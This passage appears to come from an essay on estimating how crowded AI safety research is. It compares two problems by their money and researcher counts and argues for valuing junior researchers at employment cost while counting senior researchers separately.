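| Researchers | 1,100 | 5,000 |
| Total at $100,000 per researcher | $610 million | $600 million |
| Total at $400,000 per researcher | $940 million | $2.1 billion |

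If money and people are counted separately, a donor should choose the second problem, where money is five times as scarce, and a researcher should choose the first, where researchers are about four and a half times as scarce. Valuing a researcher's time at $100,000 and adding it to the money makes the two problems look equally crowded. At $400,000, the first problem looks less than half as crowded as the second, so a donor using that total would choose the problem that already has more money.

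Separate figures have a drawback too. If funders can easily hire more researchers, it doesn't matter much that the second problem has so little money and so many people, because its funders can hire fewer people and spend the savings on computing. A single total that values researchers' time at employment cost would then be the better measure. The choice depends on whether a funder can get more researchers for roughly what it costs to employ them.

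A funder can probably hire more junior AI safety researchers, since training programmes turn away most of their applicants. Hiring people who can lead a team is much harder. A sensible estimate would therefore value junior researchers at their employment cost and report the number of senior researchers separately. The $736 million total for 2025 covers only employment cost. McAleese's count doesn't separate senior researchers from junior ones, so the number of people who could supervise a larger field is still missing.
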